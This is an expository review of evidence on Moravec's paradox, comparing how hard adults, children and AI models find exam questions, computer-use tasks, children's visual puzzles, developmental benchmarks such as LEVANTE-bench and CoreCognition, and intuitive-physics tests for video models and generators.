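The medical questions that students found hardest were slightly less likely than the rest to be trivial for the models. 70.4% of them were trivial, but this isn't evidence of Moravec's paradox, because 75.6% of all the medical questions were. The other three tests show the same pattern more clearly. The medical correlation is also low partly because the models did so well. Nearly all of them answered three quarters of the questions correctly, so there was little variation in model difficulty to correlate with student difficulty.

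These tests contain almost no questions that are easy for students and hard for models. This is to be expected, because exams cover what schools and universities teach and leave out what children learn without lessons. The tests therefore provide little evidence about half of the paradox, the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

Smaller studies of language mostly find the same pattern. A garden-path sentence tempts readers into a wrong first interpretation, as in "While Anna dressed the baby spat up on the bed". *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that six versions of such sentences had much the same order of difficulty for people and for models. Larger models also matched people better on which individual items were harder. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on tasks that involve judging what texts mean, and found a correlation of 0.52 between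 their performance across 19 combinations of task and language.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports no relation between how well human markers agreed about a question and how well models marked children's short answers to it. Markers may disagree because a marking scheme is vague, whereas models often struggle with children's spelling, so the two difficulties have different causes.

*CogToM* (2026) also compares models' accuracy with agreement between people. It is a benchmark for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel. On most tasks, the models' accuracy was close to the rate at which two experts gave the same answer. The exceptions were tasks on which experts agreed more than 90% of the time but the models scored only 30% to 80%. On tasks labeled "Percept", the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%.

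### Where easy tasks stay hard

Tasks that involve looking at a screen break the pattern more often. *OSWORLD 2.0*, a June 2026 benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks in which a model operates a computer. One is to file an expenses claim using receipts, emails and bank records spread over several programs. Annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled user. Tasks that would take under 30 minutes counted as easy for people, and those that would take over two hours counted as hard. A task counted as easy for agents (models that carry out a task step by step on their own) if five models averaged more than 0.7 out of 1 in partial credit, and as hard if they averaged less than 0.3.

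Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. The share fell to 57.4% for tasks of medium length and 44.4% for tasks that were easy for people, so tasks that were harder for people tended to be harder for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. In one task, a pop-up window keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent works from a screenshot, and by the time it clicks, the window has moved.

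The 11.1% is weak evidence because it may represent a single task. The percentages fit a split of nine easy tasks, 61 medium and 38 hard. Few tasks could have counted as easy for agents, since the best agent averaged only 54.8% of the available credit. The benchmark's makers had also looked for long tasks with features that give agents trouble. By contrast, the best agents complete 79% to 83% of the previous version, whose tasks take people about two minutes. Pooling the two versions would strengthen the positive relation.

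*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use in experiments to make people work for their pay. Each model received the instructions as text and the task as an image, and tried each task 20 times.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding the two numbers in a grid that add up to ten | 97.6% |
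| Decoding letters with a lookup table | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribing distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Completing a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues observe that economists have traditionally regarded addition as more demanding than visual searches such as counting zeros, whereas the models did better at addition. The contrast is real, but it rests on only two of the eight tasks. The researchers didn't measure how hard any of the eight is for people, and the others don't fit the pattern as neatly. Decoding letters is simple clerical work, and the models did it well. Sudoku takes careful reasoning, and it was their worst task, perhaps partly because an answer counted as wrong if it ran past 2,048 tokens, including working. Even on counting zeros, one model,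 Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85% of the time.

### An index built on the paradox

Schaal studied the question across the whole US economy, using how much people differ at a task in place of how hard it is, as Erdil's argument about natural selection suggests. Three language models rated tasks from 0 to 2 on "performance variance", or how widely trained workers differ at them, though Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only about 60% of the tasks. Schaal's instructions gave drawing blood as an example of a 0 and devising trading strategies as an example of a 2. The models also rated the tasks for three other explanations, and Schaal averaged the four ratings into an index of exposure to automation.

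Schaal found that management, science and technology jobs were the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs the least. Schaal considers this consistent with Moravec's paradox and reports a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index that also used a language model to rate tasks.

The index can't test the paradox because no machine attempted any of the tasks. Schaal told the rating models that high variance means a task "may be easier to systematize", and that a score of 2 means most automatable. The index therefore assumes the link between human differences and machine ability. Its agreement with another set of ratings by a language model shows only that such models give consistent opinions, not that those opinions are right.

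The same jobs rank differently when researchers measure how well models do the text-based parts. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, raters accepted 69.0% of the models' answers in installation, maintenance and repair and 68.4% in construction, but only 56.0% in management and 54.8% in the sciences. Both rankings can be correct because the study left out purely physical tasks. Models may well be worst at the physical work that fills most of a builder's day, but better at writing a builder's paperwork than a manager's.

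### Why the sign depends on the pool

Within one kind of task, what makes a task hard for people often makes it hard for machines too. A longer programming job has more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Different kinds of task also vary in whether the machine has to read text, interpret an image or move an object. A METR researcher reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

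These figures show how the sign can flip. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Suppose its horizon for visual tasks is 60 times shorter, about five minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about five times shorter than their horizon. Because the curve is symmetrical, they should succeed 20% of the time on tasks about five times longer.

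| Task | Human time | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Visual task A | 5 minutes | 50% |
| Visual task B | 25 minutes | 20% |
| Software task C | 1 hour | 80% |
| Software task D | 5 hours | 50% |

Within each kind, the longer task is harder for the model. Across all six possible pairs of the four tasks, however, the longer task is easier for the model in three and harder in two, with one tie, which leans towards the strong version. If we add a one-minute software task, at which the model would succeed about 99% of the time, the longer task is harder in six pairs and easier in three. The strong version then fails, even though the model's abilities have not changed.

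Tasks that suit machines unusually well can distort the result just as much. Epoch AI points out that measuring time horizons with chess in the 1990s would have led to absurd predictions about AI.

Among adults and students, none of the measured correlations between human and machine difficulty is clearly negative. They range from about zero to moderately positive on language tests and exams, and in METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people strongly predicts machine failure. These data don't support the strong version of the paradox, that tasks in general tend to be easier for machines when they are harder for people. But the data come almost entirely from work that people do at a desk. They don't cover the skills Moravec had in mind, such as a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Comparisons with young children, such as LEVANTE-bench, are a separate line of research.

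### The sample nobody has drawn

No study has sampled tasks without regard to whether they interest anyone and then measured how well both people and machines do them. Mertens and colleagues came closest, because they took their tasks from O*NET, which a government department compiled for reasons unrelated to AI. But before they began, GPT-4 had screened out every task on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. Schaal kept the physical tasks but had models rate them instead of measuring performance.

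Even the full O*NET list covers only paid work. It has no entry for crossing a room without bumping into the furniture or recognising a friend's voice, though people do such things far more often than they do accounts. Anyone making a wider list would have to decide what counts as one task. If recognising a cup and recognising a chair were separate tasks, everyday objects alone could add thousands of tasks that are easy for people, and the correlation would depend largely on how well machines see. If both counted as one task, seeing would barely affect the correlation.

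A random sample of O*NET tasks, including physical ones, would still be a useful start. Researchers would have to time people on each task and then have a machine attempt it, which would mean building or renting a robot for tasks like rigging a crane or repairing a power line.

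## Tests given to both children and models: seeing, matching and reasoning

The comparisons so far have compared machines with adults and students, but Moravec's claim was about small children. One-year-olds can't take a written test, but children of three and over can point at pictures and solve simple puzzles. Several research groups have given vision-language models tasks of this kind, in some cases the same items that children attempted.

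### Picture puzzles for children

For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) picked about 100 sample pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They searched the internet for similar pictures and cut roughly 4,000 candidates down to 388 questions of 22 types. Depending on the type, the solver might find the odd figure in a grid, match a drawing to its shadow, follow a line through a tangle, count the blocks in a stack where some are hidden, or continue a pattern. Two experts had to agree on every answer.

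Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, completed the whole set and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

Chen and colleagues gave a much shorter version, with 20 of the questions, to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children had one 45-minute class period to finish. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points.

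On a 20-question test, a 20-point difference is four questions. A model that could solve exactly half of a very large pool of such puzzles would score between 30% and 70% on a random 20 of them about 95% of the time. All the children also came from one school. The 44-point gap between models and adults is solid because it is based on 388 questions, but there is very little evidence that a model sees like a child of a particular age.

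*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each. One task is to find the numbers 1 to 16 in order in a scrambled grid. Others are to read a clock or count the body parts of oddly drawn animals, such as a cat with five legs. The children averaged 95.3 out of 100, compared with 67.3 for GPT-5 and 65.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model with publicly available weights reached 40.

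Only three children were tested, so their scores show that some six-year-olds can do nearly all of these tasks but are weak evidence of how a typical six-year-old would do.

Wang and colleagues report that tracking was the models' weakest ability, with GPT-5 scoring 48 on it and 82 on visual memory. But the ability scores overlap, because each task counts towards two of them. The tracking score averages the number grid, a path-tracing task and a search for hidden figures, and the first two also make up most of the "concentration" score. A low tracking score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't follow a line.

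Neither group describes discarding questions that models could answer, but both avoided what models are good at. Chen and colleagues discarded pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. The five-legged cat tests a weakness that earlier researchers had already documented, that models answer from what they know about cats instead of from the picture. These choices make the results poor evidence on the strong version of Moravec's paradox, though they can still support the weak one. Clock reading also isn't an early skill in the relevant sense, since children learn it from lessons.

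### Following a line to the right bin

In one BabyVision puzzle, winding lines that cross each other lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person solves it by following each line through the crossings with an eye or a finger. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow one and the apple core's to the green one.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote that the cup's line goes left, curves down to become the outermost path on that side, runs along the bottom and climbs to the green bin. It wrote that the apple core's line goes left, drops down the second vertical stretch and ends at the blue bin. It then assigned the newspaper to the yellow bin because no other bin remained. The model had switched lines at a crossing, which swapped the endpoints for the cup and the apple core. Both of those answers were wrong, and the newspaper's was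 right only by elimination.

Chen and colleagues argue that models translate a picture into a language-like form before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. They call this the "verbalization bottleneck". In a tangle of lines, for example, "curves down" fits several lines and doesn't specify which of two strands is which after they cross. The bottleneck would explain why Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 67.9% on logic patterns, whose rules are easy to state, but 13.2% on the "Connect the Lines" puzzles, where adults got 89.5%.

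Some of the scores don't fit this explanation. On "Lines Observation", another type of line-following puzzle, the same model scored 83.3% while most of the others scored near zero. If following a line were hard to put into words in general, one model should not do so well on one type and so badly on the other.

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score did not improve, going from 10.8% to 9.6%, a drop of about one puzzle. They suggest that the training mostly taught the model to write longer reasoning, which helps least on puzzles that are hard to reason through in words.

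The researchers also tested whether models do better when they can draw their answers instead of describing them. They adapted 280 of the questions so that image-generating models could mark the solution on the picture, by circling the odd figure or tracing the route. Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 18.3%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8%. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines.

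Drawing didn't overcome the models' difficulties, but the test had limitations. The image generators were different systems from the models that answered in words, they were given only some of the questions, and a maze answer counted as correct only if it followed exactly the same route as the reference solution. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs to understand a picture well before drawing on it can help.

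The word "verbalization" also simplifies what happens inside these models. A vision-language model's vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers. The language model processes these tokens along with the words of the question, rather than starting from a caption. Information can be lost when the patches become tokens, when the language model processes the tokens, or when it writes out its working.

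*ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, examined a version of Qwen 3.8 and found that some visual detail was lost before it reached the language model. Two finely striped patterns, one with the light and dark bars of the other swapped, were clearly different early in the encoder but nearly identical in the final tokens.

Other information reached the language model, but the model failed to use it. The researchers spread between 6 and 20 objects over a strip ten tokens wide. A simple statistical classifier trained on the tokens identified the number of objects every time. Given the same images, the language model was right 93% to 100% of the time with less than one object per token. It got 4 of 15 strips right at one object per token and none right at higher densities. The classifier's task was easier, since it only had to choose among the seven counts it had trained on. But the tokens did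 contain the count, so at least some of the language model's errors come from how it processes images, and better wording wouldn't fix those.

### Newer models and a code tool

A model can write a program instead of relying on words or drawing. A few lines of Python can enlarge a detail, compare two shapes exactly or follow a line pixel by pixel. Companies now report BabyVision scores with a Python tool. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published scores for its K3 model and several competitors. In August Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published results with and without the tool.

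| Model | Without code | With code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – | Qwen |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2% | Kimi |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6% | Kimi |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% | Kimi |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% | Kimi |
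| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% | Kimi |
| Adults | 94.1% | – | Chen and colleagues |

The gap between the best model and adults shrank from 44 points to under 4 in about six months. Part of this gain came from letting models run code, which added 20 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score. The adults had no program to trace lines, so the model's score without code, 65.7%, is a fairer comparison of eyesight, and it is still 28 points below theirs. The scores with code matter more for judging whether a system can solve the puzzles, and they are now higher than the January result.

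The improvement without code is also large, and better training is a likelier cause than a new design. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are the same size, but the later one scored more than twice as much on BabyVision, and Qwen says that the 3.8 series builds on the architecture of its earlier 3.5 series. This undermines one conclusion from the January studies. In KidVis, larger models of the same family were hardly better than small ones. Versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion adjustable numbers scored 34.3, 38.6 and 36.3. Wang and colleagues concluded that basic perception seems to need new designs, and Chen and colleagues thought it might.

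BabyVision's questions have been public since January 2026, so later models may have trained on them or on close copies. The published scores can't distinguish the effect of this contamination from a general improvement in seeing.

The gap reappears on newer tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 questions across 17 tasks, such as counting the separate connected pieces in a picture. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered three. GPT-5.5 got two right without seeing the pictures, so the pictures helped it little. The same two models do very well on BabyVision when they can use code. Either BabyVision measures something narrower than early vision, or the new exam singles out what remains difficult for models, or both.

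OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is newer than all the models above. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, a September 2026 evaluation, found that it had improved substantially at matching fine details and reasoning about three-dimensional scenes, two of the things BabyVision tests. Leading systems still fell short mostly in exact measurement, consistency over time and specialised distinctions, such as telling apart types of cell nucleus, which a six-year-old can't do either.

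### Early and late abilities in the same models

BabyVision and KidVis contain only tasks that children can do, so they can't show whether models do better at skills that people acquire later. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, sorted into the stages of development described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Infants learn that hidden objects still exist. In middle childhood, children learn that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, and that someone across the table sees a different view. The last stage begins at about 11 with abstract reasoning, and the researchers placed mechanical reasoning, tool use and understanding other people's intentions there.

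They tried 230 models with 11 different prompts and found that models did significantly worse on the early abilities than on the late ones. Averaging the published scores within each stage shows the pattern for two well-known models:

| | Infant stage | Middle childhood | From about age 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 57.3% | 86.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 69.8% | 71.1% | 90.3% |

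Both models match or nearly match people on the abilities humans develop late, but trail them by about 14 points on those they develop early. This is closer to a reversal of the human order than any result in the studies of exams and working time.

The pattern depends, however, on which stage the researchers assigned each ability to. No children took the test. The researchers recruited their human participants online and took the order of the stages from theory. Toddlers eat with spoons and respond to what other people want, so two of the three "late" abilities, tool use and intentions, could just as well count as early. If those two move to the infant stage, GPT-4o averages 76.4% there and 77.5% on mechanical reasoning, the one late ability left. Its low score in the middle column doesn't depend on this choice.

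GPT-4o's lowest score was 43.1%, for working out what another person sees, compared with 92.0% for people. Larger models tended to do worse at this than smaller ones. These results are solid support for the weak version, at least for the models of 2024 and early 2025, the newest in the study.

To check whether right answers came from understanding, Li, Gao and colleagues also altered the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. In one question, a bridge seems to get narrower as it recedes, normally an effect of perspective. A model that answers from habit gets the original right and the altered version wrong. GPT-4o and several other large models tended to do this. Others got the originals wrong and the altered pictures right, apparently because they relied on the first impression in both. Unlike people, almost none of the models did equally well on both versions.

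KiVA, a 2025 benchmark of visual analogies by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, did include children, aged three to five. The test-taker sees an everyday object before and after a change, such as a toy that has been turned or doubled, then names the kind of change, specifies how the object changed, and picks the picture that shows a new object changed in the same way. Models such as GPT-4V and o1 were good at naming the kind of change but much weaker at specifying it and applying it to a new object. Both children and adults did better than the models at every step. The task takes no schooling, so KiVA also supports the weak version, again for models that are now old.

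### Six tasks and 1,547 children

The largest of these comparisons uses tests that psychologists designed to measure children, not to find models' weak points. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) takes six tasks from the Learning Variability Network Exchange, an international project that collects data on children's development. The children were aged 5 to 12, and 1,020 were tested at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada.

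| Task | What the child does | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% |
| Mathematics | Recognises and compares numbers, does arithmetic and fractions | 25% |
| Matrix reasoning | Finds the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern | 25% |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about what people in a story believe or feel | 25% to 50% |
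| Mental rotation | Decides which of two shapes is a turned copy and which a mirror image | 50% |

No child saw every question, because the software chose harder or easier ones to suit each child. Tan and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model to estimate how each child would have done on the questions they didn't see. They ran 22 AI models, from very small ones to GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, at least ten times on each question, shuffling the answers between runs.

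Larger models were more accurate. The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every analysed question right. Matrix reasoning was difficult even for the three commercial models, and every model scored at about the level of guessing on mental rotation.

Tasks that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, and this correlation was stronger for more capable models. It was still weaker than the agreement between two random halves of the children, mainly because models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at rotation.

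The strong version of Moravec's paradox fails on these six tasks. It predicts a negative correlation and gives no reason to expect the models' order to move closer to the children's as the models improve.

The weak version survives on the same data. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that many five-year-olds can turn a simple shape in their heads, and children don't usually learn fractions until several years later. A model that answers the fraction questions and guesses on the rotated shapes has acquired these skills in the wrong order for a child. As in the timetable of seven skills, one misplaced skill needn't turn the overall relation negative. Even if rotation were the children's easiest task and the models' hardest, with everything else in the same order, only five of the 15 pairs would be reversed, and Kendall's tau would still be

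(10 − 5) / 15 ≈ 0.33.

A correlation across six tasks is still a rough measure. A task's average difficulty also depends on the questions its designers chose. If the mathematics task had more fractions and fewer number-recognition questions, it would be harder for children, and the order of the six tasks could change even if the children and the models stayed the same.

Within each task, the models' order of difficulty correlated weakly, but mostly positively, with the children's. In mathematics, children were relatively good at addition and had most trouble with multiplication and fractions. The models had most trouble counting objects in a picture, which most children can do before they start school. An overall mathematics score would not show this example of Moravec's paradox.

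Tan and colleagues also asked whether models make the same *mistakes* as children. For each question they compared the share of children who chose each answer, d, with the share of a model's runs that chose it, m, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(d‖m) = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ).

The KL divergence between the children's and the model's shares of answers is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose that 60% of children choose the right answer, 30% choose a tempting wrong one, and 5% choose each of the other two. A model that also chooses the right answer 60% of the time, but chooses one of the unpopular answers 30% of the time and each of the remaining two 5% of the time, scores about 0.45 because its mistakes differ from the children's.

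In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models came closest to the errors of less able children, who were often younger, and large models came closest to those of more able children. Some of this pattern may come from the measure rather than from a real resemblance between small models and young children. If a model never picks an answer in ten runs, the researchers set its share to a trillionth so that the formula still works. When 5% of children choose that answer, it alone adds about 1.2 to the divergence, far more than the misplaced 30% did. Small models avoid this penalty because they scatter their answers. Large models that always give the same answer receive the full penalty whenever they are compared with children who make many mistakes.

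The test design may have lowered the models' scores. Tan and colleagues shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels, a sixteenth of the pixels in a KidVis picture. *ResVision* found that better resizing and zooming added 3.4 to 4.9 points to the average score on 29 other benchmarks, so picture size matters, though hardly enough to explain guessing. The commercial models could also write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, which may have cut off their reasoning on the harder patterns. Prompt wording also greatly affected small models' scores. Qwen 0.8B, for example, scored from 28% to 57% in mathematics depending on the prompt.

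These changes had little effect on mental rotation scores. In trials with smaller models, including three trained specially for spatial reasoning, no prompt wording reliably produced scores better than guessing. All three specially trained models scored exactly 59.0% with the basic prompt, but a model could get the same score by favouring one answer position. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the positions, the models' advantage over chance disappeared.

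The questions are on the internet, so some models may have trained on them. That would raise their scores, which makes the failure on rotation more striking. Tan and colleagues point to specialised vision networks that solve rotation problems very well, so the pictures contain the necessary information and the general-purpose models had not learned to use it. The study included none of the models that had passed 80% on BabyVision by July 2026, so its finding that models guess at rotation covers only GPT 5.3, the two Gemini models and the smaller systems tested with them.

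## Everyday physics: tests borrowed from research on infants

Infants can't answer test questions, so psychologists study what they know about objects by measuring how long they look at events. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches two similar events, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball might roll towards the edge of a table and stop, or roll off and hover in the air. If infants look longer at the hovering ball, researchers infer that they expected it to fall.

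Infants react this way to many physical events in their first year. Such expectations are among the earliest skills Moravec's paradox could apply to, and computer scientists have adapted the method to test AI models that process video.

### What a long look means

Psychologists agree that infants look longer at many events that surprise adults, but they disagree about why. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes the competing explanations. Infants may have specific expectations about objects, or something in the display may hold their attention. They may also be both surprised by the event and keen to explore it.

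Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, showed six-month-olds the same object until they lost interest, then showed them either a new object or one that had secretly replaced the first. Looking time rose in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish a broken expectation from simple novelty. Social looking could, because infants did more of it after the secret switch. Pupil size is another possible measure, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports no clear general response in the pupils of infants aged nine to ten months.

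Infant studies compare how long a group of infants looks at each event, whereas model studies measure the percentage of correct answers. Nobody can convert that percentage into an age in months, and the human scores in this section all come from adults.

### From looking time to prediction error

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. LeCun, one of the researchers, favours this kind of model. The researchers trained it by hiding parts of ordinary videos and adjusting it until it could predict a simplified description of what was missing.

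To test the model, they show it a few frames of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the frames into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the numbers for the frames that follow. The encoder then processes the frames that actually followed, and the program adds up the differences:

surprise = Σ |predictedᵢ − actualᵢ|

The program moves forward two frames and repeats the calculation until the clip ends. The clip's "surprise" score is just the average prediction error. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the impossible clip has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

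The possible and impossible clips have to match closely because V-JEPA's surprise differs only slightly between them. In tests of object permanence, the idea that objects continue to exist when hidden, its average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. Surprise varied more than that among the possible clips alone, because some scenes are harder to predict.

Matching also has to prevent a model from scoring well just because one kind of movement is easier for it to predict. IntPhys, the best-known test of this kind, and its successor IntPhys 2 do this by showing each scene in four versions. In one IntPhys 2 scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and normal without it. A model that always predicts straight movement more easily gets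 the pair without the brick right and the pair with it wrong, which is no better than guessing.

### A nearly perfect score and a harder test

V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right on IntPhys, whose clips show simple computer-generated objects, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. Untrained copies of the network were close to chance on IntPhys. A model that predicts pixels and two vision-language models also did little better than untrained networks. On a separate set of IntPhys clips, V-JEPA did at least as well as adults recruited online. Both V-JEPA and the adults did worse when the impossible event took place behind a screen.

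The ability did not depend on a huge variety of video. Garrido and colleagues retrained a smaller version of the model on only 128 hours of instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, and it still got more than 70% right on every concept in IntPhys. It was still less efficient than an infant, because the training repeated those hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

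*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is much harder. Its scenes are realistic, with shadows, detailed backgrounds and a camera that sometimes turns away and back. Objects also stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
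| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Adults | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even these low scores overstate the models' ability. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues published each model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings. On that set's 506 pairs, the best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would typically reach about 53.6%, almost exactly V-JEPA's score. The researchers tested each model only once on the held-out set, where V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Someone guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in twenty.

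The adults also had the harder task, because they judged each clip on its own while V-JEPA only had to compare two clips. The gap of about 40 points is therefore strong evidence for the weak version of Moravec's paradox, at least for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier. Humans develop this skill early and nearly every adult has it, but models that could already pass university exams had barely begun to show it.

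### Which concepts models learn

Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA with untrained networks on each concept separately, using a smaller model than the one that scored 98%.

| Concept | Collection | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence: hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 51.4% | 85.7% |
| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | IntPhys | 51.2% | 86.3% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 51.7% | 83.7% |
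| Support: objects without support fall | GRASP | 58.4% | 98.1% |
| Gravity: dropped objects fall | GRASP | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| Inertia: objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 54.3% | 62.0% |
| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | GRASP | no reliable gain | |
| Collision: an object moves when another hits it | GRASP | no reliable gain | |
| Constant colour | GRASP | no reliable gain | |

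This order only partly matches infants'. Infants look longer at a ball that seems to fall through a table from about two months, but they don't react to a ball that speeds up or slows down wrongly on a slope until about seven months. V-JEPA learned gravity but showed no reliable grasp of solidity. Colour fits better, because infants also start using it late, at nearly a year, to tell whether two objects are the same.

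V-JEPA 2 shows a similar weakness on IntPhys 2. It got 24 of 52 solidity pairs right when the camera was still, slightly worse than guessing. Its best result was 51 of 68, on continuity with a moving camera. With so few pairs, any single score could be luck, but solidity appears to be a weak spot in two collections.

Garrido and colleagues suggest that solidity and collisions are hard because the model receives too few frames per second to follow a quick contact, and because such contacts are rare in its training videos. They add that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. On InfLevel, V-JEPA failed at gravity as well as solidity, but those tests required information from an earlier clip, which the model couldn't retain.

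These tables show how well a trained model does on each concept, but not the order in which it learned them. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children and measured when each ability reached 80% of its eventual gain. Judging which of two points is farther away took 4.6% of the training, simple physics 8.7%, tracking motion 17.4%, and separating objects from their surroundings 69.8%. The researchers warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test is. Their physics test also leaves out object permanence, because the model works from only two frames at a time.

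### Describing physics and showing it

A language model can state the rule that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time, and use it to solve an exam problem. A video generator, which produces a clip from a picture and a written description, has to show a ball falling at the right speed, and being able to state the rule doesn't guarantee success at this.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, gave eight video generators 40 such tasks and measured the results with tracking software. A generator can earn up to 15 points for keeping the objects consistent and up to 85 for correct physics. The best generator, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8. Clips made from the correct equations averaged 97.5 for physics alone, so errors in the measuring software do not explain the low scores.

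Free fall was one of the weaker tasks, with an average score of 26.6. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, so 12 to 15 of those points had nothing to do with falling. On physics alone, the clips averaged only about 14 to 17 out of 100. By contrast, all eight generators scored above 93 at showing liquid settle at the same level in connected containers. That task ends in a still picture, whereas free fall requires the right timing throughout.

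Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided measuring speed directly, because a generated clip has no reliable clock or ruler. They instead compared two objects in the same scene. For example, two blocks of different mass on identical slopes should reach the bottom together. If they take times t₁ and t₂, the score is

S = 1 − |t₁ − t₂| / (t₁ + t₂).

Blocks that take two and three seconds score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Across eight kinds of motion, six generators averaged between 0.15 and 0.42, although all of them scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. The two scales aren't comparable, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.42 means little. The wide spread in physics scores among clips of nearly equal visual quality is more informative.

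A third test, Physics-IQ, shows a model the start of a filmed experiment and compares the next five seconds it generates with the real recording. *Physics-IQ Verified*, by Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), revised 57.6% of the samples. The old and new rankings of six generators agreed only moderately (Kendall's tau of 0.46), with about four of the 15 pairs changing order. On the corrected version, the best of 17 models scored 45.5% in September 2026, according to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), the paper that introduces that model.

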